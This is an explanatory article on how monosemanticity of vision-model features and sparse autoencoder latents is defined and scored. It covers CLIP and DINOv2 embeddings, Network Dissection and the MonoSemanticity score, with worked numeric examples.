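# Monosemanticity in vision models: how it is defined and scored with CLIP and similar encoders, and why the scores are fragile

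## What are a feature, a sparse autoencoder and an image encoder?

Monosemanticity is the property of responding to only one concept. The term comes from interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and describes the small parts that make up a network's internal state. In a network that processes images, a part that responds only to parrots is monosemantic, while one that responds to both cellphones and rulers is polysemantic. Researchers prefer monosemantic parts because they make a network easier to understand. If a number inside the model rises only when there is a parrot in the picture, researchers can learn something about what the model has detected by reading that number, and have some idea of what they are changing when they adjust it.

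People used to judge whether a part was monosemantic by looking at pictures. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed computing the answer instead. They pass the pictures through an image encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, and measure how similar the lists are. Other measures work the same way, and all of their results depend partly on the encoder used.

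### Neurons and their top-activating images

A vision model takes in an image as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers called the activation vector. Each position in that list is a neuron, and the number at that position for a given image is the neuron's activation on that image. Pach and colleagues study a large version of OpenAI's CLIP, whose activation vectors have 1,024 entries in the inner layers and 768 in the last layer.

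Strictly, a model of this type (a vision transformer) cuts the image into square patches and carries a separate vector for every patch, plus one extra vector that stands for the image as a whole. Pach and colleagues score features on the extra vector, so each image gives one activation per neuron. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, work with the patch vectors, of which there are 196 or 256 per image depending on the model, and they also ask where in the picture a feature responds. ("Feature" is the general word for anything whose meaning is in question, whether a neuron or some other direction in the space of activation vectors.)

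To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher runs a large dataset through the model and looks at the images that activate the neuron most. The usual dataset is ImageNet, whose training set holds about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Pach and colleagues show the sixteen top-activating images for each feature. Colin and colleagues show nine, with heatmaps that mark the responsible region, and add a synthetic image optimised to activate the feature as strongly as possible. The viewer then tries to say what the images have in common. This method shows how a neuron behaves at its extreme, but little about how it behaves on the thousands of images that activate it moderately.

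The images that activate a neuron often seem to have nothing in common. Pach and colleagues open with a CLIP neuron that responds to objects ranging from cellphones to rulers. Most people who look at such a neuron's images would call it polysemantic, although cellphones and rulers are both flat, oblong and covered in small markings, and people disagree about what should count as one concept.

### Superposition

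The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. According to the hypothesis, a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each feature a direction instead of its own neuron. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere with one another. In one experiment, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions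 were 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature present at full strength also registers as each of its neighbours at about a third of full strength. This interference does little harm as long as neighbouring features are seldom present together. A neuron is one axis of the space, so it responds to every feature whose direction partly aligns with that axis.

It is less certain how much of this carries over to large models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), theorists now mainly ask how wide a layer must be before its features can be read back, and by what kind of decoder. Some features may not be single directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points to recent work on interpretable features with a more complicated geometry.

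A second reason to expect polysemantic neurons is that in some layers, nothing in the architecture makes individual neurons special. Elhage and colleagues distinguish these layers from ones where something does, such as a function that acts on each neuron separately. Without anything of that kind, one could rotate the whole activation vector, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same model with entirely different neurons. Their examples include the residual stream, the running state that a transformer passes from layer to layer. This matters for interpreting the results on CLIP, because most of the activations that Pach and colleagues study come from the residual stream. There was no particular reason to expect neurons in those layers to be monosemantic, with or without superposition, so any method that looks for better directions is compared with a weak baseline.

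### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is such a method. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the activation vectors of the first as combinations of a few pieces out of a large stock. Its encoder takes an activation vector v and computes a new, usually much longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero. Each position in z is a latent. Its decoder holds one direction for every latent, multiplies each direction by that latent's activation, and adds up the results to get an approximation v̂ of the original vector:

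z = σ(W(v − b)),  v̂ = Dz + b

Here W and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, b is a learned offset, and σ is the function that sets most entries to zero. Training adjusts W, D and b to make the squared distance between v and v̂ small, without being given a list of concepts. The hope is that if the model composed v from a few feature directions, the best way to rebuild v from a few pieces is to find those same directions. Pach and colleagues also call the latents neurons, which is a little confusing because they mainly compare CLIP's neurons with an SAE's latents.

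The two main settings in training an SAE are the sparsity limit K, which is the maximum number of latents that can be active at once, and the expansion factor, which is the number of latents divided by the number of neurons in the layer. Early SAEs encouraged sparsity by adding a penalty on the latents' total activation to the training objective, while TopK SAEs keep the K largest activations and set the rest to zero. Pach and colleagues fix K at 20 for most experiments and try expansion factors from 1 to 64.

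A third number, R², measures reconstruction quality as the share of the variation in the activation vectors that v̂ reproduces. An R² of 100% means a perfect copy, and 0% means v̂ is no better than giving the average vector every time. K has a large effect on R². On the last layer of CLIP, Pach and colleagues report an R² of 31.3% with one active latent per image, 66.8% with twenty and 74.9% with fifty. Width has a smaller effect. With K at 20, raising the expansion factor from 1 to 64 increases R² from 70.1% to 79.1% in one type of SAE. Even the widest SAE on that layer therefore leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained, and the latents describe only the part that the SAE captures.

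Two refinements of the TopK design recur in work on image features, though both began with language models. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of n inputs, keeping the n × K largest activations, so that a crowded street scene can use more than K latents and a blank wall fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch limit, so the result for one image no longer depends on the others in its batch.

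The other refinement addresses a problem with wide SAEs. As the number of latents grows, training an SAE to use few of them at a time favours narrow latents over broad ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. Their Matryoshka SAE is trained to rebuild the vector several times, first from a small initial block of latents and then from larger blocks that contain it. This pushes the early latents towards general concepts and lets the later ones specialise. In Pach and colleagues' tests on CLIP, it also lowered R² by about two or three points.

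### Image encoders and cosine similarity

An image encoder is a network that turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, that summarizes the image. Images that are alike in some respect should get embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

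Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an encoder gives a photograph of one cat the embedding (2, 1, 0), a photograph of another cat (4, 2, 1) and a photograph of a truck (0, 1, 3). For the two cats, the sum of products is 8 + 2 + 0 = 10, so the cosine similarity is 10 / (√5 × √21), or about 0.98. For the first cat and the truck, it is 1 / (√5 × √10), or about 0.14. The second cat's vector is about twice as long as the first's, but this doesn't affect the result because cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions.

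The kind of similarity the number reflects depends on how the encoder was trained, not on the formula. The two encoders that matter most here were trained very differently.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that share one embedding space. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image–text pairs, raising the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lowering it for all the wrong pairings. Training never compares two images with each other. Images end up close together in CLIP's space because training has moved them toward similar texts, so one would expect CLIP to capture similarities that people describe in writing better than those they leave out.

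Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's DINOv2 on 142 million images without text, arguing that captions only approximate what is in an image. Two copies of the network, the student and the teacher, receive different crops of the same photograph, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. The student also has to match the teacher's output at patches hidden from its own input, and a further term in the objective spreads the embeddings of a batch apart. Two images therefore count as similar, roughly, if they could pass for crops of one photograph. Human categories still influenced the training data, because Oquab and colleagues picked most of the images from a pool of 1.2 billion by searching for neighbours of pictures in existing curated datasets, including ImageNet.

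We would therefore expect similarity in CLIP to depend on meaning and similarity in DINOv2 to depend on appearance, and there is some evidence for this. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and the original DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, with the same architecture on the same 10 million images, so that language was the only difference. Among the image pairs whose similarity scores differed most between the two models, CLIP gave high scores to images with the same type of object or the same writing, even in different styles, while DINO gave high scores to images with similar colours and styles. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. The images in these pairs differ in obvious ways, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and people answered questions about these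 differences correctly 95.7% of the time.

The slogan is too simple, and it is safer to say that the direction of the difference between the two encoders depends on the images. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) compares them on ImageNet's dog breeds and finds that CLIP groups the dogs by body position and orientation, while DINOv2 groups them by breed whatever their posture. Breed is surely the more "semantic" of the two, and orientation is what CLIP seemed to miss in the facing-dog pairs.

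### Why anyone wants an automatic score

The last layer of CLIP has 768 neurons, so an SAE with an expansion factor of 64 on that layer has 49,152 latents. A person who spent ten seconds on each latent would need about 137 hours. The main comparison in Pach and colleagues covers two types of SAE, five layers and six expansion factors, for a total of sixty SAEs and about 924,000 latents. Human studies do not reach this scale. Colin and colleagues collected more than 15,000 responses from about 440 recruits, a large experiment by the standards of the field, but covered only around 6,000 features across six models, and most features received one or a few judgements.

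An automatic score replaces the human viewer with an image encoder. For example, the MonoSemanticity score of Pach and colleagues averages the cosine similarities between the encoder's embeddings of pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the latent strongly. A computer can calculate this score for every latent in every SAE. Their main results use DINOv2 as the scoring encoder, with CLIP as the alternative.

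## When does an image feature stand for one concept?

Filus and Pokuciński (2026) write in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* that there is no consensus on how to define or measure monosemanticity in SAE latents. Four definitions cover most of the work on images. A feature can count as monosemantic because it responds to a single known ingredient of the data, because it matches a labelled concept, because the images that activate it resemble one another, or because a person can say what it is or where it fires. A latent that fires only on parrots meets all four definitions, but they give different results for a latent that fires on all animals, on anything blue, or on Spider-Man in every medium.

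### Responding to one known feature

The strictest definition comes from experiments on artificial data. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, generated inputs from lists of 512 numbers, one number per feature, with most of them set to zero. A fixed random projection squeezed each list into 64 dimensions, and in the main task a small network had to recover the original list. Because they had made the features themselves, they could switch on one at a time and record how strongly every neuron responded. For neuron i they computed the ratio

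rᵢ = maxⱼ hᵢ(Fⱼ) / (δ + Σⱼ max(0, hᵢ(Fⱼ)))

Here Fⱼ is the input with only feature j present, at a strength of 1, and hᵢ is the neuron's activation. The constant δ (10⁻¹⁰) only prevents division by zero when a neuron never fires. The ratio is the neuron's largest response divided by the sum of its responses. A neuron that responds to a single feature gets 1, and one that responds equally to two features gets 0.5. If a neuron responds with strength 1 to one feature and 0.05 to each of ten others, its ratio is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Jermyn and colleagues generally call a neuron monosemantic if its ratio is above 0.999, though they describe the exact cutoff as arbitrary. To pass it, a neuron's other responses can add up to only about a thousandth of the largest.

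Measurements with this ratio showed that a network's performance does not indicate how monosemantic it is. Networks with 1,024 neurons, trained at different learning rates, reached the same error with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two.

Nobody can compute the ratio for CLIP because nobody has a list of the features it uses. Even in the toy models, Jermyn and colleagues had to assume that the networks would represent the features they had put into the data, and they chose tasks that made this likely. These artificial features are also simpler than those in photographs. Each appears independently of the others, so the data has no equivalent of koalas being marsupials or beaks appearing alongside feathers.

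### Matching a labelled concept

With real images, a researcher can use human labels in place of the unknown true features. For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled a dataset called Broden with labels, mostly for individual pixels, covering 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. The networks they studied were convolutional, so each neuron produces a map of activations across the image. For each neuron, they found the activation level it exceeds at only 0.5% of locations. They enlarged the map to the size of the image, kept the region above that level, and compared it with the labelled region for every concept. Their score is intersection over union (IoU), the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one, with both areas summed over the dataset. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the score is above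 0.04.

That threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. Even with this low threshold, only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any neuron, according to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023).

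A neuron may also pass the threshold for several concepts, as Bau and colleagues point out, and they keep only the best-matching label. A neuron that responds to both cats and car fronts would get only the label that fits better. Some multiple matches are harmless because the labels themselves overlap. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black". The score measures how well a neuron fits a concept, not how many concepts it responds to.

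The choice of labels matters just as much. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron scores badly if it detects something absent from Broden, however consistent it is. In one of their examples, the method labelled a neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both descriptions fit the pictures, but the method could not have chosen "horizontal lines" from a list that lacked it.

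When they randomly rotated the activation vectors in the last convolutional layer of the network AlexNet, the number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%, although the rotated vectors carried exactly the same information. Individual neurons in that layer were therefore better aligned with human concepts than arbitrary directions were, which matters when choosing which features to score. There is less reason to expect such alignment from neurons in CLIP's residual stream.

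### Similar images, and people's understanding

Pach and colleagues define monosemanticity without labels, as the similarity between the inputs that activate a feature. Their MonoSemanticity score (MS) measures this similarity. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, use a related measure that compares a feature's top-activating images with random ones. Defining monosemanticity by similarity requires only images and a scoring encoder, so it is practical for hundreds of thousands of latents. It relies on the encoder giving similar embeddings to pictures of the same concept and dissimilar embeddings to pictures of different concepts.

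The last definition refers directly to people. Colin and colleagues test whether someone who has seen a feature's top-activating images and heatmaps can describe what it represents and click on the place where it fires in a new picture. This is closest to what researchers ultimately want from a feature, but it tests several things at once. A participant may fail because the feature is incoherent, because nine images were too few to convey it, or because English has no convenient word for it. Colin and colleagues also chose SAE latents because they assume these are already monosemantic. Their tests therefore measure whether people understand a feature, which is related to whether it has one meaning but distinct from it.

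### Koalas, marsupials and animals

"Koala", "marsupial" and "animal" are each one concept. A latent that fires on every animal and nothing else has a clear meaning, but it scores low under the similarity definition because its activating images include animals as different as spiders and whales.

To illustrate how low the score can be with invented numbers, suppose the scoring encoder gives an average similarity of 0.8 to two pictures of the same kind of thing, 0.4 to pictures of two different marsupials, 0.2 to pictures of two animals from a more varied set of species, and 0.05 to a picture of an animal and one of a fire engine. Suppose also that each latent fires at full strength on the same number of pictures of each kind of thing it covers, and doesn't fire on anything else.

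| What the latent fires on | Share of pairs showing the same kind of thing | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Koalas | all | 0.80 |
| Four species of marsupial | 1 in 4 | 0.50 |
| Koalas and fire engines | 1 in 2 | 0.43 |
| Ten varied species of animal | 1 in 10 | 0.26 |

The koala latent scores highest, as it should. But the latent for koalas and fire engines, which is clearly polysemantic, scores well above the latent for animals. Average similarity can't distinguish a broad latent from a mixed one, because breadth and mixing both lower it.

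Pach and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this question, although they present it as evidence about something else. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP embeddings of images from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things with a full taxonomy. They sized its nested blocks to follow the number of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. To measure how broad each latent was, they took its sixteen top-activating images, found the lowest taxonomic group containing both organisms in each pair, and averaged the depths of these groups. An average depth of 2 means that the images typically come from several classes within one phylum, and a larger number means a narrower latent.

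| Level | Latents in the nested block | Average depth | Average MS | Highest MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (broadest) | 3 | 3.33 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 16 | 2.92 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 69 | 3.85 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 359 | 3.86 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 4 (finest) | 1,536 | 4.06 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Average MS rises fourfold from the broadest level to the finest. Pach and colleagues reasonably conclude that the most specialised latents are at the finest level, which treats MS as a measure of specialisation. A latent for a whole class of animals has no more meanings than a latent for one family within it, but it scores lower because the images that activate it are more varied.

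The evidence is limited because depth does not rise steadily and the broadest level has only three latents. By the depth measure, those three are narrower than the latents at the next level, yet their MS is lower. One likely reason is that depth depends on sixteen images per latent, while MS uses every image that activates it. A latent can therefore look narrow on the images that activate it most strongly and still fire weakly on many other kinds of images. The early latents may also really be mixed, since a handful of latents has to reconstruct as much of every embedding as it can. Low MS is consistent with both explanations, and the table gives no way to tell them apart.

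### Colours, patterns and moods

Many features in vision models respond to an edge, a curve or a colour, and the images that activate them need not share an object. Such a feature is as monosemantic as any other by the first definition. Whether it meets the other definitions depends on what the labels or the encoder cover. Broden includes colours and textures, but in the evaluation by Bau and colleagues, these were enough to describe only a minority of neurons in the earliest layer of AlexNet. Raters accepted 37% of the method's labels there, compared with 71% in the last convolutional layer. They accepted 82% and 91%, respectively, of the labels that people had written for the same neurons, so most of the early neurons did have a description that people could agree on.

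The method puts common colours at a further disadvantage because a neuron's region covers only about 0.5% of all locations. If a colour fills more than an eighth of the pixels in the dataset, the overlap cannot reach 0.04, even if the neuron fires only on that colour.

Yan and colleagues found similar features in CLIP. They sorted CLIP's features by whether images or texts activate them more, and looked at a few examples of each. Among the features that images activate more, one responds to repeated patterns of many shapes and colours, and another to various objects that are partly ocean blue. A person can see almost at once what the pictures for each feature share. The captions that activate the pattern feature are much less consistent. One mentions a bed with tufted upholstery, and another is about an unnamed object that every girl should have in her bedroom.

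Whether the ocean-blue feature gets a high similarity score depends on how much the scoring encoder responds to colour compared with objects. People who judge coherence can be told what to look for, and so can vision-language models. *DUNE* (2026) uses such models as judges and instructs them to count a set of images as coherent if most of them share an object category, part, colour, texture, material, shape or some other attribute. Under those instructions, a feature for blue has the same chance of being judged coherent as a feature for boats.

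Abstract concepts also make it hard to tell whether a feature stands for one concept, because the images that share them can look unrelated. One of the text-favouring features that Yan and colleagues examine seems to respond to strong emotion. Its captions contain words like "terrifying" and many exclamation marks, while its images show a variety of unrelated objects. If this interpretation is right, the feature stands for a single concept that comparing the images would not reveal. But the evidence is thin. It consists of a handful of captions, including one that recommends a castle as the best place to show off your nails, and a sceptic could fairly argue that the feature is polysemantic and the label "strong emotion" only makes it look like one concept.

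### One subject in many forms

The best-known features in CLIP are hard cases for any definition based on appearance. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One of these neurons, in the second-to-last layer of a convolutional version of CLIP, responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, and to the written word "spider". The researchers compare it to a human neuron reported in 2005, which fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her, and her name. Gabriel Goh, who led the research, told Axios for *Seeing like an AI* (2021) that most of the neurons in the model show signs of this behaviour. A face neuron in an older image classifier, by contrast, barely responds to drawn faces.

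A fan of comics would say that the neuron stands for one concept. Someone stricter could count garden spiders and Spider-Man as two concepts, since mostly the word connects them, and could count the written word as a third. Under the similarity definition, the answer depends on the encoder. DINOv2 learned from images alone, so it is unlikely to place a page with the word "spider" near a man in a red suit. CLIP learned from images with captions and tends to group images that contain the same writing, so it should place them closer together.

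A category can also have several typical appearances in ordinary photographs. A grocery store looks like a shopfront from the street and like rows of vegetables from the inside, and a neuron that responds to both has two visual facets. Facets are easy to miss when researchers look only at one synthetic image that maximises the neuron's activation. For their multimodal neurons, Goh and colleagues developed faceted feature visualization, which generates a separate image for each facet, such as faces or text.

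Facets also complicate definitions of polysemanticity. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) calls a neuron polysemantic when the image patches that activate it most form separate clusters, the clusters line up with different class labels, and each cluster has its own clear name. If a neuron responds to shopfronts and vegetables, its patches would form two clusters with two names, but both come from photographs labelled "grocery store", so the neuron should fail the class condition. The index multiplies three scores, which Gupta and Kumar intend as a strict requirement that all three be high. But each score is about 0.5 at chance level, so failing one condition roughly halves the index instead of bringing it near zero. A neuron with two well-separated facets of one category could still get a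 fairly high polysemanticity score.

### Features that respond to part of a picture

Most photographs contain more than one thing, so comparing whole images can miss what a feature responds to. A latent for clocks would fire on pictures of kitchens, railway stations and church towers that contain clocks. Those pictures have little else in common, so their embeddings may have low similarity.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and decide that a latent stands for one concept when it responds to two. Suppose a latent fires on skis in some pictures and on snow-covered trees in others. Its images look alike because nearly all of them show winter slopes. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) describes how a feature's visual activations can mix cues from an object, its background and its texture, which makes the feature hard to sum up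 as one concept. Filus and Pokuciński treat shared context as evidence of monosemanticity, reasoning that a latent for bird wings will often fire alongside latents for beaks and feathers. But the skis-and-trees latent would fire just as regularly alongside a consistent set of other latents.

Whole-image similarity also doesn't measure whether a latent covers all of its concept. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, studied SAEs trained on patch vectors, which treat each patch of an image separately. These SAEs often split one concept among several latents, so a latent's activation map has holes inside the object it should cover. If two latents each fire on some patches of a staircase, both would have staircases among their top-activating images and could score highly, even though neither detects the whole staircase.

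One remedy is to compare only the regions where a feature fires. Gupta and Kumar crop the image to a neuron's receptive field, and Colin and colleagues use a small crop around the point of strongest response when they check people's descriptions. This works only for features that have a location. In their main comparisons, Pach and colleagues score latents on the single vector that represents the whole image, so there is no region to crop. Comparing whole images is reasonable in that case, but it doesn't show which part of the content made the latent fire.

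### Concepts without names

Yan and colleagues' pattern feature and the CLIP neuron for cellphones and rulers would both do badly in a test that asks people for a short, precise name. The pattern feature's images obviously belong together but no convenient word describes them, whereas the cellphone neuron seems to respond to several things, each of which has a good word. A researcher who records only that people could not name a feature, or only that no Broden label matched, will confuse these two cases.

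Asking people to point avoids some of this because it requires no vocabulary. Colin and colleagues note that a feature can be easy to locate but hard to describe, or the reverse. Someone who reliably clicks on the right part of a new picture has understood something about the feature, even if they can't say what. Colin and colleagues also compare different people's descriptions and ask how confident each person is. Low agreement with low confidence suggests an ambiguous feature, while a confident description that doesn't fit the images suggests a misunderstanding.

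Being able to name a feature is weaker evidence that it stands for one concept than it seems, because people are good at finding names. One of Yan and colleagues' features, for example, has the label "outdoors scenery" for a footpath, a railway track and the gates of a private chapel. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) gives a language model a list of words associated with a direction in CLIP and asks it to rate how strongly they point to one meaning. The instructions let the model count an abstract theme that it has to infer, and a judge that can use more abstract themes will nearly always find one that fits.

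We might be able to say that a feature stands for one concept if we could show that the network uses it as a single thing. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* criticises Network Dissection because a match between a neuron and a concept does not show whether the neuron plays that concept's role in the network's decisions. The same objection applies to a high similarity score or a name that everyone agrees on.

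### A matter of degree?

Because so many cases are borderline, monosemanticity can be treated as a matter of degree. MS is a continuous number for this reason, and the judge in *From Weights to Concepts* uses a scale from 1 to 5, on which a coherent list with minor outliers gets a 4. A graded score also seems to suit the features found in real models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found that the latents of an SAE trained on a language model become less specific as their activation weakens. This might be because activation strength reflects the model's confidence, or because other features interfere. In either case, a latent can be very specific on the inputs that activate it most strongly and rather mixed on the rest. Goh and colleagues likewise found CLIP neurons whose behaviour changes abruptly between medium and strong activations.

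The toy models suggest that, given the right list of features, at least some neurons fall into distinct kinds rather than differing only in degree. When Jermyn and colleagues plotted their ratio for all the neurons in a network, they found a sharp spike at 1, made up of neurons that respond to exactly one feature. Even their most monosemantic networks kept a small band of neurons that fire for a large share of the features.

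Treating monosemanticity as a matter of degree is difficult because it still requires the right list of concepts to count. For a latent that responds equally strongly to koalas, kangaroos, wombats and opossums, the toy-model ratio is 0.25 if the list consists of species and 1 if it has a single entry for marsupials. The latent is the same in both cases, and no measurement of it can show which list is correct.

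A similarity score has no explicit list, but the scoring encoder serves the same purpose because its training determined which differences between images are large and which are small. DINOv2 groups ImageNet's dogs by breed, while CLIP groups them by posture. A latent that fires on one breed in every posture should therefore look more coherent under DINOv2, and a latent that fires on dogs of every breed lying down should look more coherent under CLIP.

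## How is monosemanticity computed from image embeddings?

To score a feature with an image encoder, a researcher must choose which images to compare and how to combine their similarities into one number. Simpler methods compare a fixed number of top-activating images, while the MonoSemanticity score (MS) uses the whole dataset.

### Distances and clusters

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) tried to split polysemantic neurons into purer "virtual" ones, and needed a measure to find such neurons and check whether the split had worked. They studied the second-to-last layer of several ResNets, convolutional networks trained to classify ImageNet. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activate it most, cropped them to the relevant region and embedded the crops with CLIP. They then measured the straight-line distance between every pair of embeddings.

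They then split the crops into two groups using k-means clustering, an algorithm that assigns each point to the group with the nearest centre. They computed the average distance between crops in the same group and between crops in different groups. If the second average is much larger, the images form two well-separated groups, and the neuron is probably polysemantic. One neuron they found this way responds to both lipstick and boars.

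The method splits a neuron without CLIP, by grouping its top images according to which neurons in the layer below contributed to the response, on the assumption that lipstick and boars activate it through different lower-layer neurons. Dreyer and colleagues then used CLIP distances to check the groups, which were tighter and further apart than groups based on the layer's own activations. They left tests with human feedback to future work and acknowledge assuming that such embeddings are ideal indicators of what people find interpretable. Later embedding-based scores rest on the same assumption.

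Clustering has one advantage over a plain average, which the earlier invented similarities for koalas, marsupials and fire engines can illustrate. These were 0.8 for the same kind of thing, 0.4 for different marsupials, 0.2 for animals from a more varied set and 0.05 for unrelated things. Suppose clustering splits each latent's images into two halves and keeps images of the same kind together, except for the koala latent, whose images are all of one kind. The gap is the average similarity within the halves minus the average similarity between them.

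| What the latent fires on | Average similarity, all pairs | Within halves | Between halves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koalas | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Four species of marsupial | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Koalas and fire engines | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Ten varied species of animal | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Ten unrelated things | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The average over all pairs puts the latent for koalas and fire engines between the marsupials and the animals, while the gap makes it stand out. But this works only because the latent has exactly two meanings. A latent for ten unrelated things has about the same gap as a latent for ten kinds of animal, since neither set of images divides cleanly in two. Dreyer and colleagues repeated their comparison with three, four and five clusters and saw the same trends, but a researcher who wants to score an unfamiliar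 feature doesn't know how many clusters to ask for. (The Polysemanticity Index of Gupta and Kumar also starts from clusters.)

### Averaging over the top images

The simplest alternative is to drop the clusters and average the cosine similarities of all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of a feature's top n images. Papers often print sixteen images, which make 120 pairs.

Choosing n is difficult. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each class, so a perfect detector of a single class fires on 50 of them. If n is 100, the other 50 "top" images are ones on which the latent does not fire, and their order is arbitrary. Only 1,225 of the 4,950 pairs then consist of two images of the right class. With the similarities above, the perfect detector would score about 0.24, less than the latent for ten species of animal. Setting n to 16 solves the problem for this latent, but for one that fires on thousands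 of images, the score would then reflect only the 16 that activate it most.

Pach and colleagues abandoned a fixed number of images, n, because some features are much more specialised than others and no single n suits them all. They instead weight each image by how strongly it activates the feature.

### The MonoSemanticity score

To compute MS, each image passes through two networks. The model under study, with its SAE if it has one, gives the feature's activation on the image, and the scoring encoder gives the image's embedding. The two networks may be different models, such as CLIP and DINOv2. The calculation for one feature and N images has four steps.

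1. For every pair of images n and m, compute the cosine similarity sₙₘ of their embeddings.
2. Rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1: ãₙ = (aₙ − min a) / (max a − min a).
3. Give each pair a weight equal to the product of its two rescaled activations: rₙₘ = ãₙ ãₘ.
4. Average the similarities using these weights, counting each pair once and never pairing an image with itself:

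MS = Σₙ<ₘ rₙₘ sₙₘ / Σₙ<ₘ rₙₘ

Each pair of images is weighted by the product of their activations, so the weight is 1 for two images at full strength, 0.25 for two at half strength, and 0 for any pair that includes an image at the feature's minimum. The score is a weighted average of cosine similarities, so it lies between −1 and 1.

In an example with four images, A and B are photographs of koalas with a similarity of 0.9. C shows a pencil and has a similarity of 0.1 to each koala photograph. D shows a car. One latent has activations of 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 on A, B, C and D. A second latent has activations of 1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0, so it responds strongly to one koala and the pencil.

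| Pair | Similarity | Weight, koala latent | Weight × similarity | Weight, mixed latent | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (two koalas) | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.720 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| A and C (koala and pencil) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| B and C (koala and pencil) | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Any pair with D | any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.98 | 0.738 | 0.98 | 0.178 |

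The koala latent scores 0.738/0.98 ≈ 0.75, and the mixed latent scores 0.178/0.98 ≈ 0.18. A plain average over the top three images would give both latents 0.37, because A, B and C are the top three for both. An average over the top two would separate them (0.9 against 0.1), but only because two happens to be the right number of images in this example.

The car's similarities to the other images don't affect either latent's score, because neither latent fires on the car. MS therefore depends only on the images a latent fires on. A latent that fires on ten koalas out of fifty can score as high as one that fires on all fifty.

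The rescaling in step 2 affects neurons and SAE latents differently. An SAE latent is inactive on most images, so its minimum is 0 and rescaling divides every activation by the same maximum. This maximum cancels between the numerator and denominator, so the step doesn't change the score. Neurons in CLIP's residual stream take both positive and negative values. Rescaling maps a neuron's most negative value to 0 and the midpoint of its range to 0.5, so images with activations near 0 still get considerable weight.

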